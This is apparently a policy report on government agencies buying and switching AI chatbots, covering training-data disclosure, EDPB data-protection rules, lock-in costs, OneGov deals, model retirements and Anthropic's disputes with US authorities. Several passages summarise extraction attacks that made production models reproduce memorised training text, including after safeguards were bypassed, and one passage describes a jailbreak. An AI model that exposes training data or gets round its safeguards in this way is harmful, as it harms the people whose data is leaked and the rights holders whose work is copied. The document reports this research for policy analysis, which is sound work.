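OpenAI gives categories of sites where the Commission asks for domain names. The notice and the form both call for a list of domains such as "example.com", so a list seems to be required, though OpenAI may be relying on the notice's description of this part as a summary "in a summarized narrative form". The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that none of the 39 summaries named the websites the provider had crawled. Most named Common Crawl but not the version, which would have let outsiders look up the pages it contained. With a list of domains, a canton could at least check whether a developer had used its law collection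 or local newspapers.

Even a fully completed form has limits. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Kieran Maynard, who compiles the summaries in a database, points out that nobody audits them and that a small open model with 3 billion parameters falls into the same top size band as Gemini 3 Pro. A provider that used one licensed archive gives the same answer on the form as one that trained mostly on licensed text. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic under California's training-data law as similarly general.

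### Can a model contain personal data?

In 2024 the Irish data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, whether a trained model still counts as personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that it can, even though a model is a set of numbers and stores no list of people. Information about people can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and someone may be able to extract it.

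Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data the developer used, it is very unlikely that the data can be extracted directly from the model or will appear in answers to prompts, whether or not the user was looking for them. Authorities have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology. They may expect more testing of a model open to the public than of one that only an organisation's own staff can access. The developer has to document its case rather than simply assert that the model is anonymous.

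The test is hard to pass because language models, though they mostly learn general patterns, also memorise some of their training text word for word, especially passages that occur many times. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), a study the EDPB cites, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed this on the model then behind ChatGPT. They asked it to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began to produce other text instead, some of it copied from its training data. To confirm this, they compared the output with several terabytes of text from the internet and counted a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row were identical. For about $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. Of the outputs they checked for personal details, 16.9% contained memorised ones, such as contact information.

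That model is long out of date, and developers have since added defences, but these do not always hold. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the beginning of a passage from a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of some books once they had bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 eventually refused after reproducing only about 4%. A famous novel appears on the internet far more often than a private person's address, so these percentages don't apply to personal data, but they make it hard for a provider to claim that nothing can be extracted.

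### What unlawful training means for the agency

In the EDPB's view, a developer's unlawful training of a model does not affect later use if the model is truly anonymous. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then does not apply to running the model, though it still applies to any personal data that users put in.

An organisation that uses another developer's model has to show, if personal data remain in the model, that it appropriately checked whether the developer had trained it unlawfully. It should look at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. The check should be more thorough when the use creates greater risks for the people whose data went into training. A finding against the developer can also harm its customers directly, because an authority may order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset, or even the model, if that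 is proportionate.

The EDPB's opinion addresses supervisory authorities and leaves many questions to be decided case by case. Much of its analysis concerns "legitimate interests", a legal basis that public authorities can't use for their official tasks under the GDPR. They normally rely on a task set by law instead, so they can't simply adopt the EDPB's reasoning. National law can be stricter, as in Italy, where the data-protection code bars the use of unlawfully processed data. The opinion does not bind Swiss authorities.

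It is also unclear whether the opinion covers an agency that only sends prompts to an API. If the tax office's software sends a taxpayer's letter to a model to be summarized, the office is the controller for the letter and needs a legal basis for processing it, regardless of how the provider trained the model. But the office may or may not also be responsible for data about other people that may remain in the model's parameters.

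On a narrow reading, an office is not responsible for personal data in the model, because it never holds the parameters, cannot search them and has no interest in the people the data describes. The EDPB refers to a controller that "acquired" the model, which fits an agency that downloads a model better than one that rents access. On a wider reading, the provider runs the model on the office's behalf and for its purposes, so the office is also responsible for what happens inside the model during its request. The EDPB tells authorities to establish first who is responsible for what, and to consider whether two parties share responsibility. Mondaq's *Data protection and training AI models*, a commentary by lawyers, takes the EDPB's opinion to mean that organisations may be unable to meet their own duties if an outside supplier developed the model unlawfully.

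The narrow reading is more convincing for summarising letters, because the summary should contain only what was in the letter. It is much less convincing if an official asks the model about a named person. Any detail from the training data that appears in the answer then enters the office's files, and the office is responsible for it, including its accuracy.

An office can protect itself without settling the dispute, since the check takes little effort at this level of risk. It can read the training summary, search for rulings against the provider, keep a dated note of both, and ask for a contract term requiring the provider to report any new ruling. This would probably satisfy an authority in a routine case, but it would not establish that the training was lawful, because the published summaries are too vague.

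### Routine drafting and decisions about people

There is a good case that knowing a model's training data matters little for everyday office work. A clerk who asks for a three-line summary of a letter can check it against the letter, and knowing which websites the model was trained on would not help her correct a mistake. The model is also very unlikely to reveal a stranger's data while summarising a letter about tax.

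Even an agency that buys a chatbot for routine use has one reason to care about its training data. Providers advertise their models with scores on standard tests, and a model that met the test questions in training can score well without being good at the task. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. An office that chooses a model on those scores may find that it performs worse than expected. It would do better to test models on its own documents that have never been on the internet.

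The argument weakens when an agency uses the text to make a decision about someone. A summary of a taxpayer's letter can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the taxpayer's illness. If the clerk no longer reads the letters because the summaries are usually good, she will refuse the extension without knowing about the illness. If the model omits such details more often for people who write in poor German or have foreign names, nobody will notice the pattern from a single case. Knowing the training data might suggest where to look for this bias, but not how often it occurs.

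The legal demands also rise when an agency uses a model to help make decisions about people. The GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German company SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An office that lets a model rank applications for housing benefit therefore can't necessarily avoid the rule by having an official sign each result. The EDPB's opinion on AI models doesn't cover automated decisions or sensitive data, such as health information, so it gives agencies less guidance on the uses with the highest risks.

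Testing is more useful here than disclosure, though it takes work. The tax office could take 300 past requests for more time to pay, copy each one with only the name or the quality of the German changed, and compare the model's responses to the two versions. A consistent difference would be a reason not to use the model for this task, whatever the provider had published. The result would apply only to the version tested, so the office would have to repeat the test whenever the provider replaced the model.

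## What makes it hard to leave a provider?

Lock-in occurs when leaving a provider would cost a customer so much that it stays even though rivals offer better terms. Most of these costs are ordinary, such as staff time, reworked software, repeated tests and a new contract. A provider can profit from them without forbidding customers to leave, as long as it keeps its price just low enough that leaving would cost more than it saves.

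### The arithmetic of staying

The figures in this example are invented. An agency with 5,000 staff pays $25 per person per month for a chatbot, or $1.5 million a year. A rival offers an equally good one for $20, which would save $300,000 a year. Switching would cost $700,000: $500,000 for two hours of every employee's time at $50 an hour, and $200,000 for technical work. The agency would need about 2.3 years to earn that back, so it would lose $100,000 by switching for a two-year contract, and it stays with its current provider.

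The current provider can make the same calculation. Spread over 5,000 seats and 24 months, the $700,000 cost of switching comes to about $5.80 per seat per month, so the provider can charge up to that much more than the rival before the agency would save money by leaving. Over five years, the figure falls to about $2.30. The provider can ask for the premium again at every renewal because the agency would still have to pay to switch.

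A provider that expects to collect an extra $700,000 later can afford to give away roughly that much to win the agency, so over the whole relationship the agency may pay no more than it would if switching were free. But it saves money at the start and pays more later, perhaps from another manager's budget, and in between it has little power to press for better terms on data.

### Prompts, tools, indexes and trained models

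An agency that uses an API keeps adjusting its hidden instructions to fix particular mistakes. One line stops summaries from leaving out dates, and another keeps replies in formal German. These lines correct one model's typical errors, and a different model may make different ones. After copying the instructions to a new model, someone has to rerun the test cases and judge the answers. The tests can also favour the current provider. If the office saved the old model's summaries as the reference answers, a rival that words things differently will score worse even when its summaries are just as good.

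Many programs also let the model use tools. Suppose the tax office's assistant can look up a taxpayer's payment history. The office's software sends the model the question and a structured description of the functions it may call. The model returns the function's name and the taxpayer's number. The software runs the lookup and sends back the result, which the model uses to write its answer. OpenAI and Anthropic format these messages differently, but free software libraries translate between them, so this part is easy to move to another provider. Checking whether the new model calls the right function at the right moment takes longer. Tools that run on the provider's own servers, such as its file search, are the hardest to replace, because the rival's version may work differently or not exist.

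An assistant that answers from an agency's own documents usually relies on an index. To build it, the software cuts the documents into passages and uses an embedding model to turn each one into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand or more numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. When an official asks about payment extensions, the same model turns the question into a vector, and the software looks for the nearest passages. Each embedding model arranges meanings differently, so an agency that changes models can't use the new one to search vectors made by the old one. If the two models produce lists of different lengths, the search fails. If the lists are the same length, the software returns passages that have little to do with the question, which is worse because no error message appears.

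Rebuilding an index can be inexpensive. At ten cents per million tokens, a typical price for embedding, an agency would pay $50 to embed a million pages of about 500 tokens each. But it needs the original documents, and if it uploaded them years ago to a provider's file search and kept no orderly copy, it has to get them back first. An agency can avoid most of this work by choosing the embedding model separately from the chat model, since it can then replace the chat model without rebuilding the index.

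Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on the agency's own examples, ties the agency more closely to the provider. The examples might be 5,000 past letters with the replies that officials approved. The provider runs the training and keeps the resulting parameters on its servers. The agency usually can't download them, because they would include much of the provider's own model. When the agency leaves, it takes only the examples and has to tune and test another model from scratch. Many offices can avoid the problem, because a good prompt with a few sample letters often works about as well.

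### Suites, approvals and habits

Microsoft 365 Copilot can draw on the emails, files and calendars that an office keeps with Microsoft. A rival chatbot needs a connection to each of these, and the office has to check that staff cannot use it to read files they aren't allowed to open. The office can usually add Copilot to an existing contract, but a rival may need a new tender. If the vendor includes the assistant in the price of the suite, dropping the assistant saves no money.

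Security approval is another hurdle. A US agency needs a formal "authority to operate" before it puts a system into use, and this can take months for each new product. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, described the process as one of the main things that GSA's shared platform spares agencies, according to Bracken (2026), in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*

Staff habits may matter most. Officials save prompts, build small assistants for recurring tasks and keep months of work in project folders, and few of these transfer neatly. Jessica Tillipman, who heads procurement law studies at George Washington University, calls this behavioural lock-in. She told a webinar in August 2026 that "most people just stay with whatever it is" because moving is such a pain. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports her remark and a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27%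 of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved. If an agency takes away a popular tool, some staff may therefore switch to personal accounts.

### What happened to the one-dollar deals

Low introductory prices create all these ties faster. In August 2025 GSA reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under OneGov, its programme for negotiating technology prices for the whole federal government. Agencies paid a dollar or less for a year of access. By May 2026 they had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to a GSA official.

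Tillipman analysed the deals in a paper in March 2026, six months before they were due to end. She argued that the nominal price makes a purchase look exciting and low-risk, while operating costs, dependency and lost bargaining power come later. She pointed to the federal procurement rules on "buying in", which means bidding below cost in the hope of recovering the loss through later work at higher prices. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal", she wrote, and she urged agencies to settle later prices and exit rights while they could still walk away. She based her argument on the rules, the theory of switching costs and resellers' published pricing, at a time when no deal had yet been renewed.

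The renewals have begun. OpenAI's came first, and *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reported it in September. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives Anthropic's terms, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) gives Google's.

| Provider | Introductory price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
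| OpenAI | $1 per agency, until 30 September 2026 | 50% off the price per token, no minimum order, the $15 monthly fee per user waived, until 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1, extended to the end of October 2026 (reports differ on whether per agency or per user) | 40% off the price per token, no minimum order |
| Google | $0.47 per agency, extended to 15 November 2026 | Extended again on the same terms, until 28 February 2027 |

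Under the new OpenAI and Anthropic deals, an agency's bill depends on how much text its staff send and receive. At an assumed average list price of $5 per million tokens, less a 50% discount, a clerk who has the model summarise 30 letters a day, at about 500 tokens each, would use some 300,000 tokens a month and cost the agency 75 cents. A programmer whose coding assistant works through 400 million tokens a month would cost it $1,000. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester whom Wilkinson quotes, warned that a few power users can run up a disproportionate share of the bill. Gartner, another research firm, says usage pricing makes costs hard to predict because vendors do not show clearly how they count tokens.

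The outcome is better for agencies than Tillipman's warning implied. Their price did not jump from a dollar to the full rate, and with no minimum orders, they can stop buying at any time. GSA evidently kept some bargaining power, probably because three companies were competing for the same customer. Anthropic signed even while it was fighting the Pentagon in court. Google still charges 47 cents, perhaps because it has yet to win enough users.

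Still, the value of the 50% discount depends on the price it applies to, which OpenAI sets for each new model. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), GSA's summary of the deal lists some protections: "most-favored pricing", which normally means that no comparable customer pays less, and a review after one year. The agreement also requires OpenAI to give GSA data on usage and savings, which should help GSA in the next negotiation. The first full year of bills will give a much better idea of the cost than the announcements do.

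GSA (2026) puts the savings from OneGov's AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million employees with access. The announcement does not show how GSA calculated this, but such savings are normally the difference between the price paid and the regular price. The figure probably overstates what the government saved, because many agencies would not have bought a licence for every employee at the regular price. It does give an idea of how large a discount the companies were willing to offer to get their products into federal agencies.

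The price of GSA's shared platform, USAi, has also risen. It was free for about a year, and since September 2026 agencies have paid a platform fee plus the cost of their usage.

### When the provider changes the model

An agency that is happy with its provider may still have to change models, because developers retire old models to free up hardware for new ones. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*, and requests to a model fail after its retirement date. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told customers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. On 23 November, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, so offices that depend on Opus 4.5 have to test its successor over Christmas.

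For the tax office, this means repeating the earlier test with 300 pairs of letters, having caseworkers mark a sample of the answers, adjusting the prompt and running everything again. The office then has to update its data-protection records and get the new version approved. Sixty days is enough for one application if the tests already exist. An agency with 40 applications and no tests will probably accept whatever replacement the provider recommends. Providers can also withdraw the testing tools. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that OpenAI planned to shut down Evals, its service for running such tests, on the same day that Sonnet 4.5 retired.

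Companies that resell models set their own retirement dates, often earlier than the developer's. On 31 July GitHub (2026), a Microsoft company, announced that it would remove Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September. Its customers got about a month's notice and lost the model three months before Anthropic's own customers did. T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT services company, resells models to European customers. Its *Scheduled for Retirement* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu that T-Systems planned to drop on 30 November, including Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched less than six months earlier.

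A model can also change without being retired. An agency that calls an API can usually request a dated version, which stays the same until the provider retires it. In a web workspace or an office suite, the vendor decides when to replace the model, and staff may notice only that the answers read differently. An agency that runs an open-weight model itself can keep one version for as long as it likes.

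When a provider retires a model, the agency also gets a chance to leave. It has to repeat its tests anyway, so testing a rival's model alongside the recommended successor adds little effort. The technical work of switching is therefore a smaller obstacle than it appears, because an agency does much of it every year or so even if it stays with the same provider. The best time to invite other offers is just after a retirement notice.

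### Evidence from audits and spending

Few studies directly measure what public bodies pay to switch chatbots, so most of the evidence concerns AI purchases or cloud services in general. The most detailed audit is *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for the US Congress. GAO selected 13 AI purchases at the General Services Administration and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials in charge.

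Several of these officials discovered too late that they lacked a right they needed. The federal disaster agency, FEMA, bought an AI system that assesses damage from images, but could not share the results with other federal and state bodies because it had not secured the data rights when it awarded the contract. FEMA was short of time when it bought another system, which helps communities draft disaster plans, so it used an existing contract and could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. In a third case, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for.

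Replacing a provider is also slow. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under the normal federal rules can take two years to award, longer than many models stay on sale. A senior GSA official compared today's AI market to the search engine market of the early 2000s and advised agencies not to commit to the next AltaVista.

GAO picked the 13 cases for their variety, so the results do not show how common these problems are. Many of the cases involve AI other than chatbots, such as face matching, and the contracts predate the one-dollar deals. The audit is good evidence of how agencies end up without the rights that would let them leave a provider, but GAO did not measure how many wanted to leave or what it would have cost them.

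Britain's public sector depends on a few large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers. In 2023/24, 95% of central and local public bodies spent money on their cloud services, according to a Computer Weekly analysis cited in The Next Web's *Britain’s public sector runs on US cloud* (2026). Of the £17.7 billion the public sector spent with major technology suppliers, £9.9 billion went to hyperscalers or their resellers. These figures cover much more than AI, but they matter for chatbots because the same companies host most of the leading models.

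Horton (2025), in *A Decade After Breaking Up Big IT*, gives a much lower estimate for public-sector cloud spending, at more than £1 billion a year. The estimates may differ because payments to resellers can cover other products. Horton also quotes Chad Bond, a director at the software supplier Zaizi, as saying that the government had swapped dependence on large contractors for dependence on cloud platforms. Bond's firm competes for some of that work.

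Britain's competition authority studied the cloud market for three years and found that Amazon and Microsoft had "significant unilateral market power" and that customers rarely switched. It accepted voluntary commitments from them instead of imposing rules. These findings are stronger evidence of lock-in than high spending alone because, as vendors point out, customers also concentrate on a few suppliers when those suppliers are good and cheap.

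### What gateways and falling prices solve

Chatbots may well tie customers down less than older software did. An official who can use ChatGPT can learn to use Claude or Gemini within minutes, since all three have a text box, a button to attach files and a list of past conversations. Mikalef and colleagues found that some European officials already switch between two tools. Many providers also accept requests in OpenAI's format, so to switch providers a programmer may have to change little more than the address and the name of the model.

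An agency can also put a gateway between its programs and the models. This software receives every request in one format, forwards it to the model the agency has chosen and returns the answer. The agency keeps its prompts, logs and access rules in the gateway and can send the same test letter to three models in an afternoon. USAi and the T-Systems service both work this way, and USAi also removes part of the approval delay.

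Prices have fallen steeply. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $2.50 for the more capable GPT-4o by late 2024. A provider can't easily raise its prices while its rivals keep cutting theirs. However, AI agents that work on a task for an hour use far more tokens than a chat does, so an agency's total bill can grow even as the price per token falls.

These points address the technical side of lock-in quite well, covering request formats and, if the agency keeps its own documents, indexes. But fine-tuned models are still not portable, and testing is still necessary. A gateway also does little about an assistant inside Word or Outlook, because the vendor controls which models appear there. The gateway's operator also becomes a supplier that can raise fees or, as T-Systems' retirement list shows, drop models.

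The invented agency illustrates the remaining disagreement. A perfect gateway would remove at most the $200,000 of technical work, leaving the $500,000 of staff time, so the provider could still charge about $4.20 per seat per month more than the rival. If staff needed only half an hour each to adapt, the cost of their time would fall to $125,000. The agency would then recover its outlay in 13 months, even with all the technical work, and should switch.

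The dispute is largely about how much time staff lose when they change tools. Half an hour is probably an overestimate for people who ask occasional questions, but Tillipman's concern is more convincing for those who have built their daily work around saved projects and custom assistants. The share of such users is growing as assistants take on longer tasks and connect to more of an office's systems, so evidence from simple chat windows will understate future lock-in.

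### Rights to switch under EU law

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of "data processing services" a right to change provider. The contract may not require more than two months' notice. After that, the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible. The customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. Until 12 January 2027 providers may charge only what the switch costs them, and from that date they may charge nothing.

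The Act does not mention language models, so the first difficulty is deciding whether it covers chatbots. Its definition covers digital services that give customers on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of "configurable, scalable and elastic" computing resources. The stronger reading is that this includes enterprise workspaces, APIs and suite assistants, because the Act's recitals expressly include software delivered as a service. Staff can also sign in when they like, the provider shares its hardware among many customers, and the office can add users within minutes. A narrower reading would cover rented servers but not chat subscriptions, because the office buys a finished application and never configures its computing resources. A chatbot that a contractor built mainly for one ministry is exempt from some of the duties, including the ban on charges.

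Even if the Act applies, it helps least with the most important switching costs. It entitles customers to their inputs and outputs, but not to anything covered by the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. An office could take its conversations, documents and saved prompts, but probably not a model tuned on its letters. The ban on transfer charges saves a lot of money for an organisation with huge video archives in the cloud, but little for an office moving text. A million pages of plain text take up about three gigabytes and cost less than a dollar to move at ordinary cloud prices.

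The Act requires comparable functions after a move only for basic infrastructure such as servers and storage, not for finished software. A fixed-term contract may also include a proportionate penalty for leaving early. Swiss public bodies can't rely on the Act because it protects customers in the EU, although some providers may offer everyone the same terms.

### US guidance and GSA's new clause

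US agencies have to rely on purchasing rules. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, of April 2025, tells agencies to address vendor lock-in, data use and intellectual property in their AI contracts, and to seek bids that offer portable data and models, clear licences and transparent prices. The memorandum places no duty on vendors, so its effect depends on what each contracting officer can negotiate. The budget office also wanted agencies to pool their experience in an online repository. GAO found that none of the four agencies it studied was ready, because their policies did not require them to record what they had learned. GAO recommended that they start recording these lessons, and all four agreed.

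GSA has since written terms that agencies can use directly in contracts. It published a draft clause in June 2026 and issued the final version as a formal departure from its existing regulations, effective 19 October. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The law firm Wiley explains in an alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, that the clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature, and that it overrides conflicting terms of service. A longer public rulemaking will follow.

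The clause requires a contractor that is replacing a model to make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor while the old model still runs, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If the contractor identifies a change that makes answers less accurate or weakens safeguards, it must report the change within seven days. The agency may also run its own automated tests on the system its staff use, so it doesn't have to rely on the vendor's demonstration.

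Zava, who writes about managing AI suppliers, notes that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee, and that a reseller of another company's model only has to pass on the retirement notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor. A federal office that buys Claude through an integrator therefore still depends on Anthropic's retirement dates.

The clause also does more to ensure deletion than to help an agency move its data. When a contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete the agency's data, including fine-tuned parameters and embeddings, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This protects official data, but an office that forgets to ask for its index first will lose it. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June draft also required vendors to let agencies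 export data in open, machine-readable formats. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the versions, so an agency that wants this right should check the final wording before relying on it.

In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, an essay on an earlier draft of the clause, Tillipman (2026) agreed that federal contracts had weak exit rights and did too little about dependence on vendors. But she argued that GSA had loaded one clause with buyer protections, limits on where models may come from and politically motivated conditions on their output. GSA later dropped most of the language about ideological bias. Her concern about overloading the clause remains reasonable, because if few vendors accept it, an agency has fewer providers to switch to.

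### Testing the exit

Even if its contract allows it to leave a provider, an agency has to test whether it can. In an exit test, the agency exports a sample of its conversations and documents, rebuilds one index, and has perhaps 50 employees from different teams do their normal work with a rival's chatbot for two weeks. It records how long they need to adapt, which tasks fail and what the technical staff have to change. Volunteers tend to be more enthusiastic than their colleagues, so the agency should pick the participants itself and include people who rely heavily on the current tool.

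The test result replaces guesses about the cost of switching with a dollar figure. If the invented agency learned that switching would cost $325,000 instead of $700,000, the most its provider could safely charge above the rival's price would fall from about $5.80 to $2.70 per seat per month. That could save the agency up to $375,000 over a two-year contract, far more than the test would cost. But the agency has to run the test early enough to leave time for a new tender, because the provider has no reason to lower its price if it knows the agency can't buy anything else before the contract expires.

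## What happens when access is cut off?

An agency that chooses to change providers can pick the date and run both tools side by side for a while. It can't do that when it loses access against its will, which may happen in four ways. The provider may refuse a use the agency wants. The agency's own government may ban the provider. A foreign government may order the provider to stop serving customers abroad. The service may break down, or the provider may withdraw it, as companies do when they retire a model.

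Breakdowns are the most common cause. On 10 June 2025, for example, a fault kept many people from using ChatGPT for much of the day. Breakdowns rarely lead to disputes, because everyone wants the service back. The other three causes have all affected public bodies since 2025, and in 2026 each involved Anthropic.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

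Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that today's models are too unreliable to choose targets by themselves. He also warned that AI can combine scattered, lawfully bought data into a full picture of a person's life, and that existing law does little to prevent this. The department replied that it planned neither use and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

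The department's position had some merit, because officers need to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation, and elected officials, not companies, answer for the armed forces. But "lawful" is a weak limit where legislators have not yet written a law. Anthropic had also stated its restrictions openly, so the department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else.

On 27 February 2026, after talks with Anthropic had failed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Departments that relied on them had six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that could sabotage government systems or spy through them. The formal designation followed in March. It restricts the military's use of Claude and defence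 contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

### What agencies had to replace

The Treasury stopped using Claude within days, and other agencies moved to OpenAI and Google, according to Gend's *US Treasury Ends Anthropic Use*, a vendor blog post relaying Reuters' reporting. The State Department switched its internal chatbot, StateChat, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was almost a year old by then. So an agency could replace the model behind an ordinary chat assistant in about a week if it accepted a weaker one. Little is public about what broke or how much the changes cost.

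Claude was harder to remove from products that other companies had built on it. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, list three that are common in the federal government: Microsoft's Copilot, Amazon's Bedrock, and the platforms of Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software the military was using in connection with operations involving Iran. An agency might depend on Anthropic without having a contract with it.

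They add that nobody can reliably tell whether finished software was written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. This makes it nearly impossible to certify that a system contains no such code. But it is less of a problem for continuity, because finished code keeps running even if the agency loses access to Claude.

Goodwin and Salem think the six-month phase-out suggests that the ban came more from institutional pressure than from a real security concern. But even if the department truly distrusted the supplier, removing the tool overnight from systems in use during a conflict could be more dangerous than keeping it for a few months.

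The government's later conduct supports their suspicion better. In April the White House was discussing the use of Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview, in federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). It was also drafting a way for agencies to work around the Pentagon's designation, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* (2026). By the autumn GSA had renewed Anthropic's government-wide discount. A civilian agency that had removed Claude in March could therefore buy it again before the end of the year, but it would have paid to switch twice.

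### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in March in two courts, because the department had based its action on two different statutes. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the presidential order and one of the designations later that month. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

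In her full ruling in August, Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). In her view, the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no real reason to believe the company would sabotage its own model.

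On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the department enough evidence that the model could be unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company which openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of supply-chain risk that lets the government blacklist it.

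The statute at issue in the San Francisco case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", which is easier to apply to an American company. Still, Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, since both laws are about covert interference and Anthropic had announced its limits in advance.

Lin's ruling remained in effect after the September decision, so one designation was unlawful and the other valid. Anthropic said it was considering further review. A contractor must keep Claude out of its Pentagon work but may use it for other customers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling and complains of the uncertainty for contractors. CCIA is a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic, but the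 complaint is reasonable. Most AI providers forbid some uses of their models, and after the September decision any US agency's supplier could face the same treatment if the Pentagon objects to its limits.

### Models withheld from foreign users

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including US agencies. Its other models kept working.

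The reason was a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the technique could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account, in which the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the statement, this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic complied but argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

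In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal basis plausible, and stronger than that of the supply-chain designation. US export rules cover technology as well as goods, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation, as it had done to stop sales of advanced chips to China. But Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the rules did not yet cover it.

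The Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a set of approved US organisations on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a safeguard against the technique. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Very few offices could have come to depend on Fable 5, because Anthropic had launched it only three days before the order, and offices using older Claude models noticed no change. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* (2026), a British newsletter on technological dependence, therefore overstates the effect when it concludes that any UK hospital or bank "standing on Claude" lost the service.

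The newsletter's larger point is still correct, though. The US government showed that it can make a company withdraw a model worldwide within hours, and a foreign public body had no notice and no right of appeal. A future order could cover a model that thousands of offices have used for a year.

Next, in late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a couple of dozen partners, which the US government had approved one by one. The Commerce Department cleared the models for general release twelve days later, on 9 July, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). Such a delay does little harm to an office that writes letters, but it may matter more to a cybersecurity agency, because attackers and defenders both want the newest model.

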